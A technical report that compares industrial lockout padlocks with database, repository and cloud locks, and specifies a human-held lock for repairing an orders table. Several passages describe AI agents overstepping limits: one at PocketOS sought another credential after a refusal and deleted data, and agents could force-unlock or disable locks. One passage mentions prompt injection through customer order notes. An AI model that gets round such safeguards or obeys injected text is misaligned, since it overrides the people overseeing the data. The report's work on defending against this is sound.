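When the system refuses a trial change, that shows only that one account could not make one kind of change by one route at that moment. Ruth can only test the routes she has listed, so she would miss a password that someone left in an unrelated file and forgot. Each kind of change also needs its own trial. A database may refuse to delete a locked order but still allow a command that empties the whole table, because some databases don't apply row-by-row rules to that command.

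A mechanic can test the isolation by pressing the start button while everyone stands clear, because if it has failed, the machine runs and nobody gets hurt. Ruth can't safely test whether deletion is blocked by asking the hosting company to delete the disk that holds the database, because if the request succeeds, the table is gone. If the company offers a practice mode that checks a request without carrying it out, she can use that. Otherwise, she or an administrator has to read the permission settings, which is weaker evidence, like looking at the position of a switch without testing the circuit.

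The trials also don't show what an agent will do after a refusal, because the test program sends one request and records the answer. The agent at PocketOS looked for another credential when the one it had didn't work. To learn whether the coding agent would do the same, the company would have to run the agent itself against a locked copy of the table and watch what it tries. Even then, a good result in one run wouldn't guarantee a good result in the next.

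## How existing database, repository and cloud locks compare with a padlock

Software already has many kinds of lock, and Ruth's company would save a lot of work if one of them could do a padlock's job. OSHA's requirements suggest six questions to ask of each:

1. Does it refuse the change, or only signal that somebody objects?
2. Does it cover every route to the resource?
3. Does it name its holder?
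4. Who can remove it?
5. Does it survive a crash or a lost connection?
6. Do people or programs use it for anything else?

A lockout padlock does well on five of the criteria. Its performance on the second depends on the worker, because each padlock secures only the switch it is attached to. The vendors don't present their products as counterparts to a padlock, so the ratings below are this report's own judgment.

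### Locks that last as long as a transaction

According to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, most commands in this widely used open-source database automatically lock the table they touch, in one of eight modes. Many programs can hold the mode for ordinary edits at the same time. Removing the table takes the strongest mode, which blocks even programs that are only reading it.

Ruth can also ask for a lock by hand. Locking the whole orders table against changes would stop the shop from taking new orders, so she can lock only the 1,200 rows she is repairing. Other programs can still read those rows and add new ones to the table. No one else can change the locked rows, including the table's owner and the database's administrators.

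PostgreSQL releases the lock when the transaction ends. Ruth commits each batch before starting the next, so she would lose the lock at 10:15. To keep it, she would have to do the whole repair in one transaction and commit it at 11:30.

This works fairly well because nobody else can see her changes until she commits. The billing agent's 10:45 run finds that the orders and invoices agree, though both are wrong, and leaves them alone. She can add up the 1,200 orders and confirm the $48,000 before she commits. If her connection drops at 11:20, she loses 80 minutes of work, but the database returns the table to its 10:00 state, so nobody sees it half-repaired.

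However, the lock makes other programs wait instead of refusing them. By default they wait indefinitely, so PostgreSQL's documentation advises against keeping a transaction open while it waits for a person, which is what Ruth would do each time she checked the payment records. The lock also creates its own equivalent of stored energy, because a clean-up job that tries to delete one of her orders at 10:20 will hang, then go ahead as soon as she commits.

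A migration is worse, because it usually needs the strongest lock. If the coding agent starts one at 11:00, the migration queues behind Ruth, and every later request for the table queues behind the migration. The shop could not even read its orders until 11:30. The company can limit this by setting the database to cancel any request that has waited a few seconds. The agent then gets an error, but the error doesn't include Ruth's reason for needing the rows.

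Somebody can also release Ruth's lock by ending her session. The command for this works even on a session that is idle in the middle of a transaction, as hers would be whenever she was reading payment records, according to *Killing a specific session*, a recipe from the computing-book publisher Packt. An administrator can run the command, and so can any program that uses Ruth's own account. PostgreSQL's source code lets only superusers, accounts with unlimited rights, end a superuser's session. Making Ruth a superuser would therefore protect her lock, but it would also give unlimited rights to a coding assistant working in her window.

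A single transaction is still the best existing method for a short repair inside one database, and there is nothing to build. It works much less well for a repair that lasts days or involves other systems.

PostgreSQL also has advisory locks, whose meaning the application's developers choose. They might agree that lock number 7 means "a person is repairing orders". The database records who holds lock 7 but doesn't connect it with the orders table, so the lock affects only programs that request it before they write. It would affect the clean-up agent's queued jobs only if their developers had written them to do so. An advisory lock is therefore a tag, and a fragile one, because PostgreSQL removes it when the session that took it ends.

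### Withdrawn privileges and read-only settings

Revoking an account's permission to change orders blocks those changes, and the block survives a crash because the database stores permissions with its other data. But it is easy to revoke too little, because an account's permissions in PostgreSQL are the sum of those granted to it directly, those it gets from its groups, and those everyone has through a built-in group called PUBLIC. If the billing agent can update orders through a group, revoking its own permission doesn't stop it, and revoking the group's permission would stop every other member too.

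Revoking permissions also can't keep out the table's owner. Crunchy Data's *Privileges* explains that the right to alter or destroy a table comes with ownership, so nobody can revoke it separately, and members of the owning group inherit it. Superusers can restore a revoked permission, and 2ndQuadrant's *REVOKE* says that the database treats their grants and revocations as if the owner had issued them. Nothing at the table shows who revoked a permission or why, so a colleague might restore it to fix what looks like a fault.

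Read-only settings block much more with one command. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a read-only transaction blocks inserts, updates and deletions on ordinary tables, all commands that create, alter or drop anything, and changes to permissions. An administrator can make this the default for a whole database. In an example from AWS's *Oracle read-only tables and partitions and PostgreSQL Aurora replicas*, a new session then fails to insert a row.

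PostgreSQL's default_transaction_read_only only sets a starting value, so a program can still declare its next transaction writable. *default_transaction_read_only*, a page on the PostgreSQL settings reference site postgresqlco.nf, describes it as "not really a security setting" for this reason. It protects people from their own mistakes, but an agent told to fix errors can get past a read-only error with one line.

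Google's hosted version of PostgreSQL closes this gap. Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* describes a setting with three values: off, on and locked. A program can switch "on" back to "off", but a "locked" session stays read-only until it ends. Among other uses, Google suggests the setting for sessions that use tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software. A locked session also can't call the function that ends other people's sessions, so an agent in one couldn't remove Ruth's row locks by ending her session.

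An administrator can apply "locked" to all of an account's future connections, but Ruth would still have to close the sessions the agent already has open. If someone sets the value during a transaction that is already writing, ordinary changes can continue until that transaction ends. She should also test whether the agent can connect with the setting switched off, since in ordinary PostgreSQL a value that a program requests when it connects overrides the account's default. The setting covers the whole database, so the billing agent couldn't write to any table for the 90 minutes, which may be acceptable for an agent that runs once an hour.

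### Locks on files, branches and infrastructure

Repository and cloud locks protect things around the database. Their makers change details such as who may remove a lock, so a company should check the current documentation for its own version and plan.

Git Large File Storage (Git LFS) extends Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, to handle images and other files that Git can't merge when two people edit them at once. When a designer locks a logo, the server records the lock under the designer's name. If a colleague tries to upload a changed logo, the colleague's copy of Git LFS checks the server for locks and stops the upload. A setting on the colleague's computer turns this check off, and not every server does its own check, so an agent that can edit its own settings could skip the lock. The unlock command also has an option to remove another person's lock, if the server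 allows it.

GitHub, which hosts code, enforces its branch locks on its own servers. A branch is a separate line of versions, and locking one makes it read-only. A repository's administrators can ignore the lock unless they have turned on a setting that applies it to them too. GitHub's newer rules have a bypass list that can include teams, roles and apps. Coding agents can connect to GitHub as apps, so an agent on the bypass list isn't locked out. Ruth could lock the branch that the deployment system takes its migrations from. That would close one of the nine routes to the orders table, but it would also hold up her colleagues' releases.

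Terraform creates and changes servers, databases and networks to match a written description, and it keeps a "state" file of what it has built. Before changing anything, it locks this file so that two runs can't corrupt it. The lock records the account, computer, time and operation, which makes it one of the better-labeled locks in this comparison. But it protects only the file, so it doesn't stop an agent from changing the servers through the hosting company's website or interface.

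If Terraform crashes, the lock may stay on, so Terraform has a force-unlock command that needs only the lock's ID. When a lock blocks a run, the error message displays that ID and mentions an option that turns locking off. A person who knows that the other run has crashed needs this information, but a coding agent told to get the deployment working may use it without checking whether the other run has crashed. Terraform's hosted version also lets a person lock a workspace by hand to stop new runs from changing it, which is closer to what Ruth needs.

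Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has one management lock that prevents a resource from being deleted and another that also prevents changes to it. Each lock applies to every account, however powerful, until someone removes it, which only a few roles can do. PocketOS had no lock against deletion at its hosting company. An agent with an owner's credential could still remove an Azure lock and then delete the database, but it would have to make two requests instead of one.

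Azure's locks apply only to requests to manage resources. Changes to the data go to the database by a different path, so the billing agent could still overwrite every order even with the strictest lock on the database server.

Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of computers. Its admission controls inspect each request to create, change or delete something after Kubernetes has confirmed who sent it and before it takes effect. A company could use these controls to build a lock by writing a rule that refuses to start new copies of the three agents until Ruth releases her lock, with her name in the refusal. But when an agent's program crashes, Kubernetes can restart it in place without a new request, so the rule doesn't apply to the restart. An administrator can also delete the rule. Kubernetes deliberately doesn't apply webhooks, which are outside checks that a company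 adds, to changes in the webhooks' own configuration, because a faulty one could then lock everybody out permanently.

### The locks side by side

| Lock | Refuses the change? | Routes it covers | Names its holder? | Who can remove it | Survives a lost connection? | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockout padlock | Yes | The switch it hangs on | Yes | The holder, or the employer under strict conditions | Yes | None allowed |
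| PostgreSQL row or table lock | Makes it wait | All changes made through the database | The session and account | The holder, administrators, programs on the same account | No | Constant, automatic |
| PostgreSQL advisory lock | No | Programs that ask for it | The session and account | The same | No | Whatever developers choose |
| Withdrawn privilege | Yes | The accounts that lost it | No | The table's owner and superusers | Yes | Ordinary access control |
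| PostgreSQL read-only default | Until a program overrides it | New sessions | No | The agent itself | Yes | Reports, standby copies |
| Google's locked session | Yes | That session, or an account's new ones | No | Nobody within the session; an administrator for later ones | Yes, if set on the account | Reports, audits |
| Git LFS file lock | On the uploader's computer, and on some servers | Uploads of that file | Yes | The holder, and others the server allows | Yes | Everyday editing |
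| GitHub branch lock | Yes, outside the bypass list | Changes to that branch | No | Repository administrators | Yes | Release freezes, old branches |
| Terraform state lock | Yes, unless a run turns locking off | Terraform runs that share the file | Yes | Anyone with its ID and access to the file | Usually | Every run |
| Azure management lock | Yes | Management requests, not data | Only in an optional note | A few powerful roles | Yes | Standing protection |
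| Kubernetes admission rule | Yes | Requests to the cluster | If its author adds a name | Cluster administrators | Yes | Policies of every kind |

None of the software locks passes on all six questions, and their failures tend to fall into two groups. PostgreSQL's row locks cover almost every route but disappear when the connection ends. Permissions, branch locks and Azure's locks last, but they leave some routes completely open or don't identify the person who depends on them.

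The last column matters because it affects how people and programs respond to a lock. PostgreSQL takes table locks for nearly everything it does, and Terraform locks its state file on every run. They learn to expect these locks to clear by themselves in a moment, and to assume that a stuck one is left over from a crash and should be removed. Both habits are sensible with these tools but dangerous if a person is relying on the lock.

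### Locks for equipment and locks for people

Most of these locks fall short of a padlock because they were designed for other purposes. Row locks and Terraform's state lock stop programs from interfering with each other, and nobody needs them once the program holding them has stopped running. Git LFS locks keep two people from editing the same image at once. Azure's locks preserve a configuration, and they reasonably allow a person with enough privilege to remove them, because the configuration's owner may want to change it.

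Industrial sites have both kinds of lock, and SLAC's *Control of Hazardous Energy General Requirements* (2026) separates them. A worker's personal lock is red, is used only for lockout, and has one key, which the worker keeps. An administrative lock can be any color except red and may have several keys, which members of an operations group can share. Staff use it to preserve a configuration, keep a defective machine out of service, or limit a machine to trained users. SLAC forbids relying on it for work that requires lockout.

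A personal lock and an administrative lock can be physically identical. SLAC distinguishes them by who holds the key, what the lock may mean and how it may be removed. Cutting off a personal lock requires a supervisor's or manager's agreement, a written record of the reasons and much the same checks as OSHA requires before an absent worker's lock is removed. SLAC says these restrictions don't apply to administrative locks. By that standard, every software lock in the table is administrative, including those that block changes most strictly.

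SLAC lets staff use administrative locks to reduce risk where a documented hazard analysis shows no imminent hazard. Ruth's repair would meet that condition, because a wrong total would not injure anyone. If the table held settings for a machine that someone was working inside, a database lock would not be enough, and the worker would need to lock out the machine itself.

### Specifying a human-held lock

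The company can build something closer to a personal lock out of parts that PostgreSQL already has. The main part is a trigger, a piece of code that the database runs whenever a program tries to change a table. AWS suggests a trigger for making a single table read-only. (Its guide calls for an "INSTEAD OF" trigger, but PostgreSQL allows those only on views, which are stored queries, so on a table the company would use a "BEFORE" trigger.) Here the trigger consults a control record, and the table has exactly one:

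| Field | Value during Ruth's repair |
|---|---|
| Number | 42, one higher than the last lock |
| Scope | The 1,200 orders from last night's release, and the structure of the table |
| Holder | Ruth Hughes, and the identity of her phone |
| Session | The database connection she has confirmed |
| Second person | Tomas Lind |
| Message | The text that agents receive with a refusal |
| Times | Placed 9:50, expected end 11:30, alert to the second person 11:45 |
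| Exceptions | None, or an account with the rows it may change and until when |
| Progress | Each finished batch |
| State | HELD, FREE or BROKEN, with the name and reason of anyone who broke it |

The expected end only sends reminders, because the lock has no expiry. Three short routines use the record:

```
PLACE(table, scope, message, second_person)
    person = confirm_by_phone("Lock this table?")
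    if nobody confirms: stop
    begin transaction
        record = control record, locked for update
        if record.state is HELD: stop and show the holder
        record.number = record.number + 1
        record.holder = person
        record.session = this connection
        save scope, message, second_person and times
        record.state = HELD
    commit

CHECK(change)      # before each edit, deletion or change of structure
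    record = control record, locked for sharing
    if the record is unreadable: refuse
    if record.state is HELD and the change is within its scope:
        if the change comes from record.session: allow
        if a listed exception permits it: allow
        refuse with HUMAN-LOCK and record.message
    if record.state is BROKEN and the change comes from the old holder:
        refuse until that person confirms having seen the notice
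    if change.number is missing or below record.number:
        refuse with OLD-WORK
    allow

RELEASE(table)
    person = confirm_by_phone("Release this table?")
    record = control record, locked for update
    if person is record.holder:
        record.state = FREE
    else if person may override and gives a reason:
        record.state = BROKEN
        save the name and reason, and tell the holder
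    else: refuse
```

Only people have registered phones, so an agent can't place or release the lock. The lock stays in place when a session ends. If Ruth's laptop crashes, she opens a new connection and confirms it on her phone, and the record then lists that connection as hers. Programs read the current number when they begin a job. The number is a fencing token, which catches late changes after the release.

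The routines use two kinds of PostgreSQL row lock, "for update" and "for sharing", to deal with changes already under way. Every edit holds a shared lock on the control record until its transaction ends. When Ruth places her lock, PostgreSQL makes her wait for those transactions to finish, so none of them can make changes after her lock is in place. On a busy table, a steady stream of edits could keep her waiting, and PLACE might have to lock the whole table briefly first.

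The shared lock also prevents a job from relying on an out-of-date control record. In PostgreSQL's stricter modes, a transaction sees only what other programs had committed before its first query. A job that started at 9:45 and tried to delete an order at 10:20 would read the control record as it was at 9:45 and miss any lock added since. If the job first requests the shared lock on that record, and the record has changed since the job began, PostgreSQL raises an error and the deletion fails.

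### The repair with the lock in place

At 9:50 Ruth asks for the lock and touches her phone. PostgreSQL waits a few seconds for one open edit to finish and then saves record number 42. She clears the queued and scheduled work, runs her trial changes as before, and starts the first batch at 10:00.

Suppose the billing agent's owner forgot to suspend its schedule. At 10:45 the agent finds 600 orders that don't match their invoices and tries to write the first wrong total back. The trigger blocks the write, and the agent reads that the invoices are wrong. It records the task as postponed and reports to its owner, who arranges to correct the invoices. At 11:00 the deployment system tries to rename the totals column, and the database blocks that too.

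At 11:20 Ruth's laptop loses its connection partway through the last batch. The database undoes that batch but keeps the other five and the lock. She reconnects at 11:25, confirms the new session on her phone, sees from the record that 1,000 orders are done and restarts the last 200. Her phone reminds her about the lock at 11:30. She finishes at 11:40, five minutes before the alert would have gone to Tomas.

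The table adds up to $48,000. She checks that the invoices are right, confirms the release on her phone and tells the agents' owners.

With a single transaction, Ruth would have had to start over at 11:20. With the existing permissions alone, she could have kept her finished batches, but the billing agent's owner would have received no notice about the invoices.

SLAC requires workers whose job runs past one day to check each morning that their lock is still on. Ruth could easily do the same before each batch by having her script read the record and stop if the state isn't HELD or the holder isn't her.

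### What the company has to build

The specification needs more work than the routines suggest, and most of it lies outside them:

1. The control record and triggers. PostgreSQL needs one trigger for edits and deletions, another for the command that empties a table, and a special kind, an event trigger, for changes of structure. The trigger has to raise an error. If it quietly skipped a deletion, removing a customer could leave that customer's orders behind with no customer attached.
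2. A safe owner for the table. The owner can switch off its ordinary triggers, so the company should transfer orders to an account that no agent or person uses day to day. Superusers can still get past the triggers, and their number belongs in the count of people who can override the lock.
3. The phone confirmation for placing, reconnecting and releasing.
4. Changes to every program that edits existing orders, so that it sends a number and treats HUMAN-LOCK as a reason to postpone.
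5. Alerts, and the program that tests the lock.
6. A separate lock against deletion at the hosting company, such as Azure's, because no trigger can stop somebody from deleting the disk.

The first two items would have stopped the billing agent at 10:45, so a company that can't do everything at once should start with those. The fourth may well take longest, because the programs probably belong to several teams.

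The check adds a little time to each write. If it takes a fifth of a millisecond, it adds 0.04 seconds to a batch of 200 orders, which Ruth won't notice, and 10 seconds to a clean-up job that deletes 50,000 old rows. If the trigger had to query a lock service on another computer and each query took two milliseconds, the clean-up job would take 100 seconds longer. The shared lock can also cause a disk write. New orders don't go through the check, so it doesn't slow customers down.

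The company could avoid the trigger's overhead at other times by creating it only when a repair starts. But creating a trigger takes a table lock that conflicts with ordinary edits, so new writes to orders, including new sales, would wait until the open ones finished. Late changes that arrived after Ruth removed the trigger would also get through, so the permanent check is usually better.

### If the lock itself fails

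Every check that depends on another service needs a rule for when that service doesn't answer. In Kubernetes, a webhook's failure policy sets this rule. "Fail", the default in the current version, refuses the request, and "Ignore" lets it through.

If the company makes 250 repairs a year to the orders table and each takes 90 minutes, a person holds the lock for 375 hours a year, or about 4 percent of the time. During an outage at a random moment, refusing everything would needlessly block the shop's clerks about 96 times in 100. Allowing everything would expose a half-finished repair the other 4 times, which are the only times the lock is needed.

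A padlock avoids the choice, because it needs no service and stays as the worker left it. Software can come close if the table stores the last state it received and, when the service fails, keeps refusing changes if the lock was on and allowing them if it was off. PLACE must then succeed only after the table confirms that it has the new state. Otherwise, someone could start work relying on a lock the table hasn't received.

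In the specification above, the control record is in the same database as the orders, so this comes almost for free. If the database is down, nobody can change the orders anyway. If the database is running but can't read the record, perhaps because somebody has deleted it, the check refuses edits until a person has found out what happened, while the shop goes on taking orders. The other failures work out as follows:

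| What fails | Effect on the lock | What Ruth does |
|---|---|---|
| Her laptop or connection | It stays on, and the database undoes the unfinished batch | Reconnects and confirms on her phone |
| The phone service | Nobody can place or release a lock, and an existing one stays on | Waits, or asks a named colleague to use the emergency credential |
| The main database server, so that a standby copy takes over | It carries over if the copy had received it | Tests the lock again and checks her last batch |
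| The data, so that somebody restores a backup from before 9:50 | It disappears together with her repair | Places a new lock and starts again |

The switch to a standby copy, in the third row, warrants an alert because the copy often runs a second or two behind. A lock that Ruth placed just before the switch could be missing afterwards, while her screen might still show the old confirmation that it was on.

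## Several people, several locks: group lockout

Ruth's lock on the orders table protects one person. Bigger repairs involve several people who start and finish at different times, and a lock that any one of them can open leaves the others unprotected.

### Thirty locks instead of two hundred

Suppose ten mechanics are servicing a machine with twenty switches and valves. If each mechanic locks all twenty, the job needs two hundred padlocks. A hasp (a metal clamp with several holes) makes this possible by letting many padlocks hold one switch. OSHA's 2008 manual treats each mechanic locking every switch and valve as the basic form of group lockout, and it works well for a few people and a few switches. With twenty switches and valves, each mechanic has to walk the whole route twice and can easily miss a valve.

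Real jobs can be much bigger. The Chemical Manufacturers Association told OSHA during the 1989 rulemaking that some plant overhauls meant locking or tagging a hundred or more devices and needed 25 or more people. If each person locked every device, that would take at least 2,500 locks. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents power companies, said that on some jobs just applying the devices could take a day or more.

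A lockbox solves this. One person isolates the machine, puts one lock on each of the twenty points and drops the twenty keys into a box. Each of the ten mechanics then puts a personal lock on the box and keeps the key. Nobody can reach the twenty keys until all ten have removed their locks. The job now needs thirty locks, and the chemical plant would need 125.

If several crews share a job, each can have its own satellite lockbox. The crew's leader locks the main box and puts the key in the satellite box, which the crew members then lock. The leader can't open the main box until everyone in the crew has finished. OSHA said in a 2023 letter that the box doesn't have to be in the same facility as the switch.

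### Why a crew can't share one lock

OSHA's 1988 proposal would have let a whole crew rely on one lock, applied by the employee in charge. After the hearings, OSHA decided that each worker needed a lock as well. A worker with a personal lock doesn't have to depend entirely on someone else, and the lock tells everybody that the worker is still on the machine. The final rule has five requirements for group lockout:

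1. The procedure must protect each worker as well as a personal lock would.
2. One authorized employee takes primary responsibility for a set number of people.
3. That employee must be able to find out who is exposed to the machine at any moment.
4. If more than one crew or department takes part, one person coordinates them all.
5. Each worker puts on a personal lock when starting work and takes it off when stopping.

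The machine stays locked after the last personal lock comes off. The person in charge removes the group's lock from the switch only after checking that the work is complete and everyone is clear.

A car-parts factory in West Virginia makes this final check hard to skip. Workers there spend about 15 minutes at the end of each shift cleaning a laser-cutting cell. After a complete shutdown, the laser takes between 30 minutes and several hours to power up again, so the company asked to rely instead on door switches that stop it. OSHA's *Gestamp West Virginia* (2021) allowed this on conditions. Everyone who goes in puts a lock on a bar that keeps the door from closing, and carries the key inside. A designated leader must stay until everyone else is out, then press a button on the inside of the door before leaving, so the last confirmation comes from someone who can see into the cell.

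### Signatures, supervisors and very large jobs

Employers have tried to simplify group lockout in several ways, and OSHA's answers show how much of it they can drop.

In one case, three workers were replacing a pump. A plant operator locked out the energy sources and put the keys in a box in the control room. The crew's supervisor checked that the pump was dead and put a lock on the box. The workers had no locks of their own, but the supervisor kept a written log of their names and made sure they were clear before unlocking. OSHA (2021) said this broke the rule. It accepted a second version, in which the supervisor put the key in a satellite box beside the pump and each worker locked that box.

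The two versions isolate the pump equally well, but in the first, nothing else prevents a restart if the supervisor makes a mistake.

OSHA sometimes accepts a signature in place of a lock. Its 2008 manual allows this for complex equipment, such as a refinery's, based on the equipment's size, the number of people and isolating devices, how hard the devices are to reach and how the parts depend on each other. Each worker signs a work permit on arrival and signs off on leaving. The crew's leader then takes the permit to the person responsible for the whole job, who can't return the equipment to service until everyone has signed off. Because a signature can't hold a valve shut, OSHA treats the permit as a tag and requires the extra training and inspections that go with tags.

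Oregon's workplace safety agency, whose 2016 directive closely follows OSHA's manual, also lists identity cards, tear-off tags and coin-like tokens as possible substitutes. Each must identify the worker, and the person in charge must be able to reliably account for everyone.

Word of mouth isn't enough. In 2005 the federal commission that hears appeals against OSHA's citations ruled against Exelon, which then ran the LaSalle nuclear power station in Illinois, on this point. OSHA says the commission reasoned that lockout is a form of personal protection. J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides, reprints an OSHA letter about a power-industry dispute, apparently the same one. In it, OSHA said the company's procedure would have been acceptable with one small change, requiring each worker to sign the list personally before starting and sign off afterwards.

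The log in the pump case also listed names, but the supervisor wrote them. OSHA requires each worker to act personally, and its manual forbids signing on or off for another person except under the same strict conditions that apply to removing an absent worker's lock.

However, OSHA said in its 2023 letter that once the person with primary responsibility has tested the machine to verify its isolation, the other workers don't have to repeat the test. The employer must tell them that they have the right to repeat it, and a worker who wants to must attach a personal lock first. The 2008 manual allows workers to rely on another person's test in complex jobs with many people and devices.

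The same correspondent asked how workers would know if someone cut the lock off a distant switch. OSHA replied that intentional tampering is not a predictable hazard and that its rule doesn't cover it. After the PocketOS deletion, Ruth's company can't assume that tampering by agents is unpredictable.

### How group lockout can fail

A brief search found no published investigation of an accident under group lockout, so it's unclear how often the procedure fails or what usually goes wrong. The disputed procedures suggest three likely failures.

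The three people at the pump were working under the supervisor's lock. If the supervisor went home sick and somebody removed the lock by the procedure for absent workers, that person would check on the supervisor, whose name was on it, but might not check on the crew at all.

Under the power company's procedure, a worker signed on by telling a supervisor "I'm on the job," so if the supervisor forgot to write it down, there was no record of the sign-on.

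A miscount is most likely at a shift change, when people are arriving and leaving together. Suppose a supervisor has eight names on a log and counts the crew out at 3:00. A worker from the next shift, who came in early, walks out with them. The supervisor counts eight and unlocks the machine, but one of the original eight is still inside. With personal locks the count wouldn't matter, because the lock of the worker still inside would remain on the box.

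### A database lock with several holders

The lockbox is useful in software because it lets one decision control every isolation point and lists everyone who depends on them in one place. Its other benefit, saving padlocks, doesn't matter there, because a database can create two hundred lock records in less than a second.

Suppose last night's release damaged the orders and also made the 1,200 invoices and 90 refunds a hundred times too high. The refunds should be $40 each. Ruth corrects the orders, Tomas corrects the invoices, and Joan Petrie from the payments team corrects the refunds. The billing agent pays out the day's refunds in its 11:45 run. It marks each refund as sent before paying it, so a lock that blocks this update also stops the payment.

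This repair has six isolation points: the three tables, the table owner's account, the deployment system's account and the deletion lock at the hosting company. If three people each locked every point, they would need 18 locks, and somebody would probably forget to release one. With a lockbox, they need six locks and their three names on the box.

The single-holder lock specified earlier needs few changes. Its control record covers all three tables and names a coordinator, who corresponds to OSHA's employee with primary responsibility. The holder's name moves to a separate list with one row per person. An account that lost permissions for the repair gets them back only after the lock is released.

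```
JOIN(lock, rows)
    person = confirm_by_phone("Add your name to this lock?")
    begin transaction
        record = control record, locked for sharing
        if record.state is not HELD: stop
        add a row to the list: person, this connection, rows, time
            (refused if the rows overlap another person's)
    commit
    run the trial changes for those rows

LEAVE(lock)
    person = confirm_by_phone("Take your name off this lock?")
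    delete this person's row from the list

RELEASE(lock)
    person = confirm_by_phone("Let the agents back in?")
    begin transaction
        record = control record, locked for update
        if any names remain on the list: stop and show them
        if person is not record.coordinator: stop
        record.state = FREE
        record.number = record.number + 1
    commit
```

CHECK, which runs before every edit, now looks for the connection on the list. It allows the edit only if the rows belong to that person, and it keeps a shared lock on the person's row until the edit is permanent. LEAVE therefore has to wait for any batch the person still has open.

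The names are stored separately from the control record so that Tomas can join while Ruth has a batch open. Her edits hold a shared lock on the control record for as long as the batch is open, which can be 15 minutes, and if JOIN had to change that record, he would have to wait for her to finish. RELEASE does change the record, so nobody can join while the database is checking whether the list is empty.

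RELEASE also raises the lock's number from 42 to 43. The table will then reject any job that an agent planned during the repair, because the job still has the number 42, and the agent will have to start again from the repaired data. The single-holder lock should also raise its number on release.

Here is how the morning goes:

| Time | What happens | Names on the lock |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | Ruth places the lock, adds her name and tests the lock | Ruth |
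| 10:10 | Tomas joins to correct the invoices | Ruth, Tomas |
| 10:30 | Joan joins to correct the refunds | Ruth, Tomas, Joan |
| 10:55 | Tomas finishes and leaves | Ruth, Joan |
| 11:30 | Ruth finishes the orders and takes her name off | Joan |
| 11:45 | The billing agent starts its run, and the database refuses its changes | Joan |
| 11:50 | Joan finishes and leaves | None |
| 11:55 | Ruth has checked all three tables and releases the lock | None |

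If Joan had been working under Ruth's lock, Ruth would have released it at 11:30. Suppose Joan had corrected 80 of the 90 refunds by 11:45. The billing agent would have paid the last ten at $4,000 each, sending out $40,000 instead of $400. Joan could have corrected the table afterwards, but the shop would have had to ask ten customers to return the overpayments.

Between 11:50 and 11:55, Ruth does the same job as the leader who checks the laser cell. The screen where she releases the lock should show the state of the data, such as the $48,000 total for orders and the number of invoices that don't match, because if it showed only a button, she could press it without looking. Like a job lock, the lock also stays on if the list is briefly empty between shifts.

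The database can prevent a missed sign-on better than a factory can. If Tomas notices at 11:10 that he overlooked an invoice and tries to correct it, the database rejects the change until he joins again, because his name is no longer on the list. On a factory floor, he could reach into the machine without a lock. But the database can stop only people who try to change something. If Joan were just comparing refunds with orders and relying on both not to change, she could forget to join and nothing would remind her.

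A list of names is also safer than a counter. Many programs track shared use by adding one when somebody starts and subtracting one when somebody stops. Suppose Tomas, Ruth and Joan are working, and a slow network makes Tomas's phone send his departure twice. The counter drops from three to one. When Ruth leaves, it reaches zero, and the lock can open while Joan is still working. With a list, the second message would have no effect because Tomas's name would already be gone.

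In most software, a lock with several holders is a fault. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) gives two agents holding one lock as an example of an operational failure, because both then use something that only one may use at a time. Group lockout allows several holders because it is meant to keep the machine off, not to keep workers apart. The orders table needs both kinds of protection, so JOIN refuses overlapping rows to prevent two people from correcting the same total.

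### Bringing your own agent inside

Ruth may want her coding assistant, which is an agent, to help during the repair. None of the sources on lockout or on agents covers this case, so the arguments here are the report's own.

Ruth needs 15 minutes for each batch, mostly to compare it with the payment company's records. If the assistant did the comparing and cut that to five minutes, she would finish the repair in 30 minutes instead of 90, and the clerks could work on those orders an hour sooner. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because an assistant in a window where Ruth has logged in already has her access. It would be working under Ruth's lock without Tomas and Joan knowing it was there.

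On the other hand, the lock exists to keep out programs that misunderstand a half-repaired table, and the assistant may misunderstand it too. It could notice that the orders and invoices disagree and try to fix the mismatch by changing the wrong one. It also reads the delivery notes in the table, which customers write, so anyone who placed an order last night could have typed an instruction meant for an AI model. Gu and Zhu consider such an attack, in which a hidden instruction in an issue description tells an agent to deploy software at once, and for that reason they treat every action the model proposes as untrusted.

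Ruth can get most of the benefit without letting the assistant change the locked tables. The assistant reads the orders, compares them with the payment records and writes its proposed totals to a separate table. Ruth reviews them and copies the batch into the orders table from her own session. Even if the assistant is wrong or misled, the orders don't change until she acts.

Gu and Zhu found a related result in a mathematical model of an agent that releases software. A safe release in their model needs a step that can still be refused after the rollout has begun, because an incident may freeze releases in the meantime. Splitting the rollout into two phases provides that step. Copying the batch is Ruth's second phase, and she can decline if Joan has just found that the payment records are wrong.

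Some repairs don't divide so neatly. An engineer tracing a fault on a live server may need an agent to change a setting, watch the result and change it again within seconds. In that case the person could give the agent a pass, which would fill in the "exceptions" field of the control record. For the orders table, it might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | Ruth Hughes, confirmed on her phone |
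| Account | One created for this assistant and this repair |
| May change | The totals of the 200 orders in her third batch |
| How often | Once for each order |
| Ends | At 10:45, or when Ruth leaves the lock |
| May place, join or release locks | No |
| May admit other agents | No |

The limit of one change per order comes from Gu and Zhu's model, where each approval is a mark that an action uses up. One failure they want to prevent is using an approval twice, which here would mean dividing a total by 100 twice. The database should record the used mark in the same transaction as the change, so that undoing a failed batch restores the marks. A pass can't ensure that the new totals are right, so Ruth still has to check them.

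Tomas and Joan should get a message when Ruth admits the assistant, and people who join later should see the assistant listed next to her name. She doesn't need to ask for their consent, because the assistant can change only her rows. If she wanted it to change invoices as well, she would need Tomas's agreement, because he could no longer rely on being the only one changing them.

### Can an agent hold the lock?

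An agent's work can need protection as much as a person's. If the lock opens when the assistant has changed only 100 of 200 totals, the billing agent will find a half-finished batch, just as it would if Ruth had been interrupted. That seems like a reason to put the assistant's name on the list.

Putting an agent's name on the list would be a mistake, though, because everyone else has to be able to trust the list. A name on it means that a person is relying on the lock and will personally say when they no longer need it. An agent that crashes can't take its name off, and one that says it has finished before it has would expose its half-done work. If the three people took their names off and the agent's stayed on, the agent would be keeping the shop's clerks out of 1,200 orders with no person involved in the repair.

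The sponsor's name can cover the assistant's work instead. Each of the assistant's edits places a shared lock on Ruth's row in the list, so LEAVE waits until the assistant's batch finishes. If the assistant gets stuck, Ruth cancels its session, and the database undoes the unfinished batch. The pass ends when she leaves.

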